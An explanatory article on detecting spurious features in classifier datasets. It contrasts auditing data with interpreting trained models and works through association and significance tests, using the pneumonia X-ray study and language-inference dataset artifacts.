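# Finding spurious features by testing the dataset, compared with interpreting a trained model

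## What is a spurious feature, and where can one look for it?

A classifier is a program that learns from examples to predict a *label*, the answer attached to each example. To build one that recognises pneumonia, developers collect thousands of chest X-rays with diagnoses, and training adjusts the program until its answers mostly match those diagnoses. A *feature* is any measurable property of an example, such as a shadow on the lung, the make of the scanner or a mark in the corner of the film. Training does not favour the features a doctor would look for, so any feature associated with the label can help the program to answer correctly. A *spurious feature* is associated with the label for reasons unrelated to the task, so the association may not hold for examples from another source.

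The best-known case comes from radiology. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. The share of X-rays positive for pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. Technicians place a small metal token on the patient to mark left and right, and the tokens often appeared in a way specific to the site. A network that could tell the hospitals apart could therefore predict pneumonia fairly well without any information from the lungs.

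A simpler, invented example helps define the terms. Suppose technicians in hospital A put a tag on the films they take on the wards, where the sickest patients are, while technicians in hospital B tag every other film.

| | Tagged patients | Ill among the tagged | Untagged patients | Ill among the untagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 500 | 400 | 500 | 100 |
| Hospital B | 500 | 250 | 500 | 250 |

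The tag is the feature and illness is the label. The examples from each hospital form an *environment*, which is a set of examples collected under the same conditions. Examples from one computer network, or from one project in which people wrote sentences to the same instructions, would also form an environment. *Association* means statistical dependence between feature and label, whatever its cause. The tag and illness are strongly associated in hospital A but not in hospital B, where they have no association.

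If a model trained on hospital A's films comes to use the tag, the tag is a *shortcut*. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, apply the word to decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under more demanding conditions, and Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, apply it to the spurious correlations that models learn. The vocabulary is a mess. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, count several research communities that work on the same problem under different names and mostly cite their own members. (Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic and was in fact responding to cues unrelated to the sums.)

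### Four claims

Someone who says that a model has fallen for a spurious tag is making four claims at once:

1. The tag is associated with illness.
2. The association changes from one hospital to another.
3. The tag is no part of the task of diagnosing illness.
4. A particular trained model relies on the tag.

Any of these can hold while another fails, and they need different evidence.

To establish that the tag is associated with illness, one needs labelled films, a record of which ones carry the tag, and enough films to make chance an implausible explanation. Hospital A's thousand films are enough. One doesn't need a model or a theory of why tags and illness go together.

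Showing that the association changes requires labelled X-rays from at least two environments and a record of which environment each came from. Data from hospital A alone cannot show what the tag would predict in hospital B. Even a change between the two hospitals does not prove that the feature is spurious. A shadow on the lung is directly relevant to pneumonia, but it predicts pneumonia less well in a hospital with many heart patients, whose lungs can cloud over for a different reason.

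A feature can also be spurious even if it reliably predicts the label across hospitals. Zech and colleagues discuss pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. In the NIH data, X-rays positive for pneumothorax frequently show the tube as well. Because doctors everywhere use chest tubes, a model that detected tubes might work quite well at other hospitals. But it would be liable to miss a collapsed lung in the patients who most need the diagnosis, those who have just arrived in the emergency department and have no tube yet.

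Deciding whether a feature is spurious requires a judgement about the task, and more data of the same kind will not settle it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) give the example of a hospital tag on a hand X-ray, where the label is the patient's age group. The tag has no clinical bearing on age, but they write that "domain expertise is ultimately required" to recognise this.

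Experts can also disagree about what they are judging. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, due to coincidence or a third variable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, began their review with 65 papers on the subject and found that very few used this causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, would not generalise to new data, would not be used by a human, or could do harm. All four objections apply to the metal token, which may be why it is such a popular example. The chest tube generalises but is still irrelevant to spotting an untreated collapse. Bell and Wang also give an example of a harmless non-causal correlation. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the moon, so a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably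 well. Relevance to the task seems the most useful of the four criteria, and a model that relies on an irrelevant feature usually risks failing in a new environment.

The last claim is about a particular model, so the evidence must come from that model. A model *relies* on a feature if its prediction changes when the feature changes and the rest of the input stays fixed. An association in the training data makes reliance possible but doesn't establish it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares two classifiers trained on a standard collection of photographs in which about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in the corner. One was an older kind of model built on Fisher vectors, which summarise local image patches. The other was a neural network pretrained on other images. Both scored well on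 horses. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, the first model's confidence fell sharply and the network's hardly moved. Only the first model relied on the tag, although both had trained on the same collection. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the first model's answer from "car" to "horse".

Adebayo and colleagues use this kind of edit to measure how much a model relies on the tag. They take images that lack the tag and that the model does not assign to the tag's class, add the tag, and calculate the share that the model now assigns to that class. They treat a model as reliant when this share exceeds 0.85, and as normal when it stays below 0.1 for every signal they tested.

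Retellings of the pneumonia study tend to skip this step. The study's heatmaps, which mark the influential regions of an image, came from a separate network that Zech and colleagues had trained to name the hospital, but Bell and Wang describe them as if they came from the network that diagnosed pneumonia. The heatmaps are good evidence that the token identifies the hospital, but they don't show whether the pneumonia networks used the token or some other trace of the hospital. There were many other traces. The researchers divided each NIH film into 49 regions, and on average 36 of these were each enough on their own to identify the film's source with at least 95% certainty.

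### Why an ordinary test set hides the problem

Developers normally test a classifier on examples kept out of its training. They shuffle the data, train on one part and test on the rest. This catches overfitting, in which a model has memorised accidents of its training examples, because the test examples lack those accidents. It does not catch reliance on the tag, which comes from the way hospital A works and is therefore equally predictive in both parts of the shuffled data. A model that answered "ill" for every tagged film and "healthy" for every other would score about 80% on hospital A's test set, and the test could not distinguish it from a model that scored 80% by reading lungs. In hospital B, the tag rule would do no better than chance.

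Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example of a spurious feature. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with every star in the top right or bottom left of the picture and every moon in one of the other two corners. The network could solve the task by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules also work on new pictures made in the same way, so testing on those pictures cannot show which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the objects to other places, the network did no better than random guessing, which showed that it had learned location. They add that larger datasets do not remove such shortcuts, because collecting more data in the same way reproduces the same regularities.

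The pneumonia study shows the effect at full scale. It uses the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive film gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network that Zech and colleagues trained on both hospital systems reached 0.931 on held-out films from the same two systems, and 0.815 on films from a third, in Indiana. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave 0.861 on the test from the same two systems. The network scored 0.805 on films from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on films from the NIH alone, where telling the two systems apart doesn't help.

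The researchers then varied how strongly the hospital system predicted pneumonia. They drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each system, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing how the cases were split between the systems. With equal rates in both systems, the AUC was 0.739 on the internal test and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the internal test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the films there were positive, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks were using the hospital to predict pneumonia. Anyone choosing between these networks by internal test score would have picked the one that did worse in Indiana.

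Spurious features can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained two versions of a classifier to tell posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a Christian one. Before training the second version, they removed by hand many of the words that would not generalise. The original scored higher on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%), but the cleaned version scored higher on web pages about the same two subjects (69.0% against 57.3%). Delzer and Bender point out that the validation sets developers use to tune their models often contain the same spurious features, which therefore influence the choice of model well before the final test.

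Testing a model in a second environment reveals the drop in performance if labelled data from that environment is available, but it doesn't identify the feature responsible. One can look for that feature in the dataset or in the trained model.

### Testing the data

A *data audit* tests features against labels in the dataset, without the model that will perform the task (the *task model*). The auditor lists the features, measures how strongly each one is associated with the label, compares environments if there are several, and asks someone who understands the task to review the suspicious features. For hospital A, that means counting four groups of patients. The result is relevant to anyone who later trains a model on those films, but it cannot show that any given model will rely on the spurious feature. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, BiasSeeker,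 a tool for encrypted network traffic that ranks the fields of data packets by their association with the label. Its designers suspect a field when the association is strong, nothing in the network protocol connects the field to the label, and the field's behaviour is fragile across datasets. Those criteria come close to the first three claims, but testing whether a model relies on the field requires a separate check.

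Much of the early work of this kind concerned word counts in language-inference data. In language inference, a program receives a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The makers of SNLI, a large language-inference dataset, showed photo captions to paid crowd workers, who wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each caption. *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences* (Rudinger, May and Van Durme, 2017) used pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict, to show that the workers' sentences contained social stereotypes. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used the same measure to find words associated with each label. "Nobody", "no" and "never" occurred unusually often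 in contradictions, probably because negating a caption is a quick way to contradict it. "Outdoors" and "animal" occurred unusually often in entailments, and the sample answer in the workers' instructions contained both "animals" and "outdoors".

A simple classifier that received only the hypothesis got 67% of SNLI's labels right, while always guessing the most common label would have got 34%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found the same weakness in six of the ten datasets they tried. Although such a classifier is a trained model, it serves here only as a tool for auditing the dataset. It never receives the premise, so it cannot be doing inference as intended, and its success reflects a property of the dataset. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), "not", "nobody",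 "no" and "never" are still the top words for contradiction in a hypothesis-only model of SNLI. However, word counts cannot settle whether a feature is relevant to the task. A premise about a dog does entail a hypothesis that merely calls it an animal, and Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing the easy examples would also remove some genuine inference.

### Examining a trained model

The other approach examines a trained task model to find out which features it uses. An *attribution* method scores how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. Other methods test the model's sensitivity to a concept that a person has chosen, or use a small classifier called a *probe* to read properties from the model's internal activations. Another method is to make a *counterfactual edit*, which removes a feature without changing the correct label. Each finding is about one model, so a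 second model trained on the same data may need to be examined separately.

A few striking explanations drew attention to this approach. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, an attribution method that works on any classifier, and ran it on their newsgroup model. One of the words that drove the model's predictions was "Posting", which comes from the message header. It occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. Their more famous example is a classifier that called huskies wolves when there was snow in the picture. They built it to fail, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, to find out whether people would notice, though it is often mistaken for a discovery. Of 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before they saw the explanations, and 25 did afterwards.

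The tags on the horse photographs had gone unnoticed until Lapuschkin and colleagues saw heatmaps that concentrated on the lower left corner of the picture. The collection held 9,963 photographs, which hardly anyone would look through one by one. The neural network that ignored the tags used a different shortcut. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edges to make each picture square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The researchers missed this when they inspected heatmaps by eye, and found it only after a program sorted the heatmaps into clusters. An audit of the original photographs would have had no padding to test, because it was added when the pictures were prepared for the network.

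## How is the association between a feature and a label tested?

When a feature and a label each have two values, a data audit starts by counting the examples in each of the four combinations. In hospital A, 400 of the 500 tagged films show ill patients, as do 100 of the 500 untagged ones. Several standard formulas turn such counts into a single number, and the choice of formula can change which features appear to matter. The auditor must also check whether chance could have produced the number, which is harder with thousands of features.

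### From counts to a measure

*Pointwise mutual information* (PMI), the measure behind the early word counts on SNLI, concerns one value of the feature and one label. Its formula is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

Tagged films of ill patients make up 40% of hospital A's collection. Half the films have a tag and half show ill patients, so that share would be 25% if tags and illness were independent. The PMI is log₂(0.40/0.25), or about 0.68 bits. A PMI of zero means independence, and a negative PMI means that the feature and label occur together less often than they would by chance. The PMI for tags and healthy patients is about −1.32 bits.

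PMI is unreliable for rare features. If three labels are equally common, a word that occurs once in the dataset gets the highest possible PMI, 1.58 bits, with the label it appears under. To correct this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count of a word under a label. The counts for the one-off word go from 1, 0 and 0 to 101, 100 and 100, and its PMI falls to about 0.01 bits. For a word that occurs 3,000 times, 1,200 of them under one label, PMI with that label only falls from 0.26 to 0.24 bits. There is no theoretical reason to choose 100 over 10 or 1,000.

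The *odds ratio* compares the odds of a label with and without the feature. If *a* ill and *b* healthy patients have a tag on their films, and *c* ill and *d* healthy patients do not, then

$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{a/b}{c/d}$$

In hospital A, the odds of illness are 400 to 100 with the tag and 100 to 400 without it, so the odds ratio is 16. In hospital B, the odds are even with or without the tag, so the odds ratio is 1, which means the tag and illness are not associated there.

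The odds ratio does not account for sample size either. If five of ten films are tagged, and four of the tagged films but only one of the untagged films come from ill patients, the odds ratio is again 16, but ten films are too few to be confident in the association. *Fisher's exact test* measures how likely such a table is to arise by chance. It holds the totals fixed (five tags, five ill patients) and assumes the tags are assigned at random. There are 252 ways to assign five tags among ten films. In 25 of them, exactly four tags land on ill patients' films, and in one, all five do. The probability of at least four is therefore 26/252, or about 10%. This is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no association. For hospital A's thousand films, the same calculation gives a p-value far below one in a trillion.

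*Mutual information* takes every combination of feature value and label into account. It is the average of the PMIs, weighted by how often each combination occurs:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

Mutual information also equals the reduction in uncertainty about the label that comes from knowing the feature. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y), which is 1 bit when half the patients are ill. Among hospital A's tagged films, 80% of the patients are ill, compared with 20% among the untagged films. The entropy is 0.722 bits in each group, so knowing whether a film has a tag removes 0.278 bits of uncertainty.

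| | Odds ratio | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 16 | 0.278 bits |
| Hospital B | 1 | 0 bits |
| Both hospitals pooled | 3.45 | 0.066 bits |

In the pooled row, 650 of the 1,000 patients with a tag are ill, compared with 350 of the 1,000 without one. This row describes neither hospital. An auditor with only the pooled table would find a moderate association and could not tell that hospital A accounts for all of it.

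### Features with many values

Unlike the odds ratio, mutual information applies directly to features with many values, such as a scanner's serial number. But in a finite sample it comes out above zero even for a feature that has nothing to do with the label, because chance never splits the labels perfectly evenly. A standard result, which *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2019) applies to the ranking of features, gives the approximate average for an unrelated feature in a sample of *N* examples:

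$$\frac{(\text{number of values}-1)(\text{number of labels}-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

For the tag in the pooled data this is 0.0004 bits, which is negligible. If each of the 2,000 films also had one of 200 batch numbers, assigned at random, the formula would give about 0.072 bits for the batch number, more than the 0.066 bits of the tag. A ranking by plain mutual information would therefore place a meaningless batch number above a real spurious feature. A patient number that is different on every film would rank even higher. It identifies every label in the dataset, so its mutual information is a full bit, but it is useless for predicting the next patient's label.

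A feature can rank higher just because it has a few more possible values. *A Framework to Adjust Dependency Measure Estimates for Chance* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2015) gives an example using Gini gain, a related measure of association. One feature has two values and another has three, and neither is connected to the label. In samples of 100 examples, the three-valued feature scores higher 70% of the time.

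*Adjusted mutual information* (AMI) subtracts the amount expected by chance and rescales what remains:

$$\mathrm{AMI}(X,Y)=\frac{I(X;Y)-E[I]}{\max\{H(X),H(Y)\}-E[I]}$$

Here E[I] is the average mutual information after randomly shuffling the labels among the examples, the same shuffling that underlies Fisher's test. *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* (Vinh, Epps and Bailey, 2009) derived an exact formula for it, so no shuffling is needed. The formula was meant for comparing different groupings of the same data, because random groupings scored higher when they had more groups. A feature's values and the labels also divide the examples into groups, so the same correction applies. For the patient number, every shuffle gives 1 bit, so the numerator and the AMI are both zero. The batch number's AMI is zero on average. The tag's AMI stays at about 0.066 because its E[I]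 is close to zero.

The choice of denominator can change the AMI considerably. The formula above uses the larger of the two entropies, as Wang and colleagues did in their audit of network traffic. Vinh and colleagues' main version uses the geometric mean instead, and they list the ordinary mean as a third option. Suppose a hospital uses 16 scanners equally often, eight only for ill patients and eight only for healthy ones. The scanner then determines the label completely, but its AMI is about 0.25 with the larger entropy and 0.5 with the geometric mean. A many-valued feature can therefore have a low AMI even when it predicts the label perfectly.

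Subtracting the average also does not make a ranking entirely fair. Romano and colleagues tried the same adjustment on squared correlation, using unrelated variables measured on samples of 20 to 100 points. The smallest sample still ranked first too often because its scores vary more. Dividing by the standard deviation fixed this for unrelated variables but created a bias towards larger samples when the variables were related. AMI seems good enough for choosing which features to inspect, but small differences in rank mean little.

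### A test for words

A language dataset can contain tens of thousands of different words, some occurring 100,000 times and others twice. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) devised a test that accounts for both how often a word occurs and how strongly it predicts a label. They argue that in language understanding no single word should predict the label at all, but the test can be used without that premise.

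They begin with a simple model of how bias enters a dataset. Suppose that "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative film reviews, and that someone is collecting reviews by drawing them at random. Whenever a review contains "amazing" and is negative, the collector rejects it with probability *r* and draws another. Out of every 200 reviews drawn with the word, all 100 positive ones stay, and so do 100(1 − *r*) of the negative ones. The share of positive reviews among those that stay is

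$$P(\text{positive}\mid\text{amazing})=\frac{100}{100+100(1-r)}=\frac{1}{2-r}$$

Replacement reviews go through the same process, so they leave this share unchanged. The share is one half when *r* is 0 and rises to 1 as *r* approaches 1. It does not depend on the number of reviews, so a larger collection is just as biased. Gardner and colleagues offer the model as a rough approximation to the outcome of many biases, including instructions that suggest particular words to the writers. They do not suppose that people literally reject sentences in this way.

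To detect the bias, they compare the observed share of a label among the word's occurrences, p̂, with the share p₀ expected without bias:

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

The denominator is the typical size of a chance fluctuation when the word occurs *n* times, and it shrinks as *n* grows. If there are two equally common labels, substituting 1/(2 − *r*) for p̂ gives an expected *z* of √n · r/(2 − r).

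For SNLI, Gardner and colleagues set a significance level of 0.01 and divided it by the 28,000 words they were testing, a correction known as Bonferroni's. The corrected threshold is a *z* of about 4.96. If *r* is 0.1, the word occurs with the favoured label 52.6% of the time, and the expected *z* is √n/19. That is 0.5 for a word with 100 occurrences, and it passes 4.96 at about 8,900. The same calculation for other values of *r* shows how quickly the required number grows:

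| Rejection probability *r* | Share of the favoured label | Occurrences at which expected *z* reaches 4.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 220 |
| 0.25 | 57.1% | 1,200 |
| 0.1 | 52.6% | 8,900 |
| 0.01 | 50.3% | 970,000 |

(At the listed number a word has roughly an even chance of passing.)

Larger datasets therefore show more artifacts, the field's term for associations that arise from how a dataset was made. When Gardner and colleagues repeated the analysis on a random 24% of SNLI, the test flagged far fewer words. The workers' habits were the same in the sample, but it contained less evidence of them. So the number of flagged words is a poor measure of how biased a dataset is, unless it is compared with the number from a dataset of similar size. *CKBP v2* (2023), which introduces a test set of plausible and implausible everyday claims, reports only 83 artifacts among 3,852 words. We cannot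 conclude that its data are cleaner than SNLI's without allowing for how often the words occur.

SNLI has three equally common labels, so p₀ is one third. A word that occurs 100 times passes the test only if at least 57% of its occurrences fall under one label. The threshold drops to 35.7% for 10,000 occurrences and 34.1% for 100,000. A very large number of words passed, many more than an analysis by PMI would suggest. Because the labels are balanced, PMI ranks words by the share of their occurrences that fall under a label, regardless of how often they occur. The five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most typical of contradictions by PMI each appear in between 0.1% and 3.2% of the contradictions.

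The *z*-statistic picks out more ordinary words. "For" and "to" had the highest values for the neutral label, which is used when the hypothesis might or might not be true given the caption. "There" had the highest value for entailment. "To" and "for" probably ranked high because workers made hypotheses neutral by adding a purpose that the caption did not mention, as the sample answer in their instructions did with puppies running "to catch a stick". A list of the most extreme PMIs would leave these words out, although they occur in far more sentences than "nobody" does.

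People can also run the test while building a dataset. *Jamp* (2023) used templates to generate a Japanese dataset for inference about time, and applied the test during construction. When a word predicted a label, the vocabulary or the template was changed. Most words in the finished dataset show no detectable association with a label, but "Vita" still does.

### Thousands of tests at once

At a significance level of 0.01, a feature with no association with the label has a 1% chance of passing the test. If 28,000 such features are tested, about 280 will pass. Bonferroni's correction prevents this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. The chance that at least one of these features passes cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is now 28,000 × 0.01/28,000, or 1%. This holds even if the features are related to one another.

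Researchers do not always correct for multiple tests. In a second analysis, on grammar, Gardner and colleagues tested whether word pairs such as "use" and "for" predict which earlier word a phrase belongs to. They set the threshold at a *z* of 1.96, which about 2.5% of unrelated pairs would exceed by chance for any given label.

Bonferroni's correction protects against even one false alarm, and the price is that weaker real associations fail to pass. The usual alternative is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the features that pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does so in three steps:

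1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the last one that is no larger than its rank times α/*m*, where α is the acceptable share of false alarms.
3. Flag that feature and every feature before it.

An auditor who uses Benjamini–Hochberg with α at 5% can expect no more than about one in twenty flagged features to be a fluke, provided that the tests are independent or related in certain ways. The choice of correction can change the results considerably. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, reports 36 correlations with and between other benchmarks, of which 33 were significant without correction. All 33 remained significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, but only 26 did under Holm–Bonferroni, a slightly less severe version of Bonferroni's correction.

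Controlling the false discovery rate seems the better default for an audit. Someone who understands the task reviews the flagged features and can easily dismiss a few false positives, but no one reviews a spurious feature that the test misses, so it stays in the training data.

A further safeguard is to repeat the test on data that played no part in the search. Ravuru and Srivastava (*UNMASK*, 2026) did this for MNLI, a language-inference dataset with more varied sources than SNLI. They took 5,000 examples, balanced across the three labels, and split them into a discovery set and a validation set. They tested each of 172 text patterns against each label, for a total of 516 tests. To pass, a pattern had to be significantly associated with a label on the discovery set by Fisher's test with Benjamini–Hochberg correction, reach a minimum odds ratio and occur in a minimum number of examples. The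 association then had to be significant and reach the minimum odds ratio again on the validation set.

Repeating the test on the validation set also gives a less biased estimate of the association's strength. Features at the top of a long list rank there partly by chance, so their odds ratios in the discovery set tend to be too high. The validation set was not used to choose them, so its odds ratios do not have this bias. But the validation set, like an ordinary test set, comes from the same collection as the discovery set, so a hospital's tag would pass the test in both.

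### Significance and effect size

With enough data, almost any association becomes statistically significant. For example, a dataset might have a million films, half of them tagged, with illness in 51% of the tagged patients and 49% of the untagged. That difference is about 20 times the typical chance fluctuation, so the p-value is tiny. Yet the odds ratio is only 1.08, the mutual information is 0.0003 bits, and a rule that labeled every tagged film "ill" and every untagged film "healthy" would be right 51% of the time. With the same percentages in a thousand films, the difference could easily be due to chance. The p-value depends on both the strength of the association and the amount of data, but only the strength affects how much a model could gain from the tag.

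It is just as easy to conclude wrongly from a failed test that a feature is harmless. A feature that occurs in only a handful of films can be strongly associated with the label and still fail the test, as in the example with ten films. The auditor then has reason to collect more data.

Even measures of effect size can disagree. Two of the patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava validated on MNLI make the point:

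| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | p-value | Share of that label's examples with the pattern | Share of examples with the pattern that have the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 0.018 | 1.0% | 83% |
| More than two words shared by premise and hypothesis | Entailment | 3.49 | below 0.001 | 88.5% | 39% |

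The clash of "always" and "never" has a much stronger association with its label than the shared words do, as measured by odds ratio. But it occurs in only 1% of the contradictions, which is at most about 17 examples in a sample of 5,000, so its p-value is higher. Shared words raise the chance of entailment only from 33% to 39%, but they occur in most of the dataset, and their absence makes entailment unlikely. Mutual information, calculated from these percentages, is higher for the shared words, at roughly 0.04 bits compared with 0.003 bits for the clash.

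A model that relied on the clash would make confident mistakes on a few sentences, while one that relied on shared words could be slightly wrong on nearly every sentence. Which pattern deserves more attention depends on which kind of error is the concern. An audit report should therefore give the effect size, the p-value and the number of examples for each feature, since a reader can't work out the other two from any one of them.

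### Examples that are not independent

All these p-values assume that the examples are independent, but often they aren't. One patient may have ten X-rays, all with the same diagnosis and from the same ward. One crowd worker may use a favorite phrase in many SNLI examples. Gardner and colleagues also counted each appearance of a word separately, even within the same example.

Treating near-identical examples as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If 1,000 films come from 100 patients with ten near-identical films each, the dataset has only about 100 independent observations. The *z*-statistic is then too large by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. A value of 1.6, which could easily arise by chance, becomes 5.1 and passes even the corrected threshold for SNLI.

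AMI has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues calculate it packet by packet, but all the packets in a network session share a label. AMI's correction for chance treats the packets as if they were shuffled individually, which breaks up the sessions and makes the correction too small. A field that only identifies the session therefore gets a substantial AMI, even though it doesn't help predict the labels of new sessions. Wang and colleagues remove some such fields beforehand, including the data stream index.

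The remedy is to treat each group of related examples, such as one patient's films, as a single unit. An auditor can keep one film per patient, or shuffle labels between patients while keeping each patient's films together. *TokEval* (2026), which compares programs that split text into pieces for language models, shuffles whole families of related programs in one analysis. In another, it uses standard errors that allow for several results from the same program. An auditor also needs to keep each patient's films together when splitting the data into discovery and validation sets, because otherwise the second test partly repeats the first on the same patients.

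## How can data show that an association holds only in some environments?

Showing that an association differs between environments requires a test of the difference itself. Repeating a test on held-out data from the same collection cannot show whether the association holds elsewhere, and testing each environment separately is a poor substitute. The same odds ratio can be significant in a hospital with 10,000 films and not significant in one with 50, and an association can be significant in two hospitals but much stronger in one of them.

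### Comparing odds ratios

The odds ratio for the tag and illness is 16 in hospital A and 1 in hospital B. The usual test compares their natural logarithms, because chance errors in the logarithm are roughly symmetric and have a simple standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac1a+\frac1b+\frac1c+\frac1d}$$

Here *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the four counts in the table. Hospital A's log odds ratio is 2.77, with a squared standard error of 1/400 + 1/100 + 1/100 + 1/400, or 0.025. Hospital B's is 0, with a squared standard error of 4/250, or 0.016. The squared standard errors of independent estimates add, so the difference of 2.77 has a standard error of √0.041, about 0.20. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a *z* of about 13.7. If the two odds ratios were equal, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time.

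*Woolf's test* extends this to any number of environments. It averages the log odds ratios, giving more weight to the more precise ones, then adds up each environment's squared distance from that average divided by its squared standard error. With two environments the total is *z* squared, here about 187, and the 5% threshold is 3.84. The *Breslow–Day test* starts from a single odds ratio estimated for all the environments together, here about 3.07. If that ratio held in both hospitals, each would have about 318 ill patients with a tag, given its own totals. Hospital A has 400 and hospital B has 250, so the test statistic is about 196, and the threshold is again 3.84. Woolf's formula fails if any count is zero, and analysts usually add one half to every count in that case. Both tests become unreliable when there are many environments with only a few examples each.

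Neither test is possible without a record of which hospital each film came from. The pooled odds ratio of 3.45 has a narrow 95% confidence interval, from 2.9 to 4.1, but the interval contains neither hospital's odds ratio. More films from the same two hospitals would only make it narrower.

Pooling can also hide an association completely. Suppose a third hospital tags its healthiest patients, so that 100 of its 500 tagged patients and 400 of its 500 untagged patients are ill. When its data are pooled with hospital A's, 500 of the 1,000 tagged patients and 500 of the 1,000 untagged patients are ill. The odds ratio is 1 and the mutual information is zero, although the tag is highly informative in both hospitals. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) uses this effect on purpose. Its training problems include three features whose correlation with the label reverses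 between environments, and the examples are in random order to hide the environments. Each feature is independent of the label in the pooled data, so a correlation test cannot flag it.

An association can also appear in the pooled data when it is absent from every environment. In the pneumonia study, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai were positive, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. Suppose that one style of metal token appeared on 90% of Mount Sinai's films and 10% of the NIH's, regardless of whether the patient had pneumonia. The odds ratio between the token and pneumonia would be 1 within each hospital system, so a test of equal odds ratios would not flag the token. With equal numbers of films from the two systems, the pooled odds ratio would be about 9.5, and a model trained on the pooled films could use the token to predict pneumonia. An auditor should therefore compare the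 odds ratios within environments with the pooled one, as well as with each other.

### Three kinds of stability

So far "the association changes" has meant that the odds ratio changes, but two other definitions are common, and they can disagree with it. Take a feature that is present in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, in two hospitals of 1,000 patients that differ only in how common the illness is:

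| | Half the patients ill | A tenth of the patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients with the feature | 400 of 500 | 80 of 100 |
| Healthy patients with the feature | 100 of 500 | 180 of 900 |
| Share of patients with the feature who are ill | 80% | 31% |
| Odds ratio | 16 | 16 |

The distribution of the feature given the label is the same in both hospitals. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) uses the standard name for this, *label shift*, which means that labels become more or less common while examples with a given label look the same as before. But the distribution of the label given the feature changes, because the chance of illness given the feature is 80% in one hospital and 31% in the other.

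The reverse situation is *covariate shift*, which *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) defines as a change in the features that leaves the distribution of the label given the features unchanged. Suppose an exposure makes 80% of people ill, and 20% of people without it also fall ill. If half the population is exposed, 80% of the ill were exposed, but this falls to 31% if only a tenth of the population is exposed. The odds ratio is again 16 in both populations.

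The odds ratio is the same whether it compares the odds of illness in patients with and without the feature or the odds of the feature in ill and healthy patients. It therefore stays constant under covariate shift, where the illness rates with and without the feature are fixed, and under label shift, where the feature's rates among ill and healthy patients are fixed. It can also stay constant when both sets of rates change. If half the patients with the feature are ill and one in 17 of those without it, the odds of illness are 1 to 1 and 1 to 16, so the odds ratio is still 16.

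The right test of stability depends on whether the feature causes the label or the label causes the feature. Pneumonia causes a shadow on the lung, so biology fixes how often ill patients have the shadow. But how often a shadow means pneumonia also depends on how common pneumonia is, so an auditor who tested the label given the feature would flag the shadow whenever two hospitals had different rates of illness. When the label causes the feature, it is better to test the feature given the label. Wang and colleagues do this for some fields of network traffic, which they compare between datasets within each class. When the feature causes the label, as smoking causes lung disease, the auditor should test the label given the feature, because the share of smokers among the ill also depends on how many people smoke.

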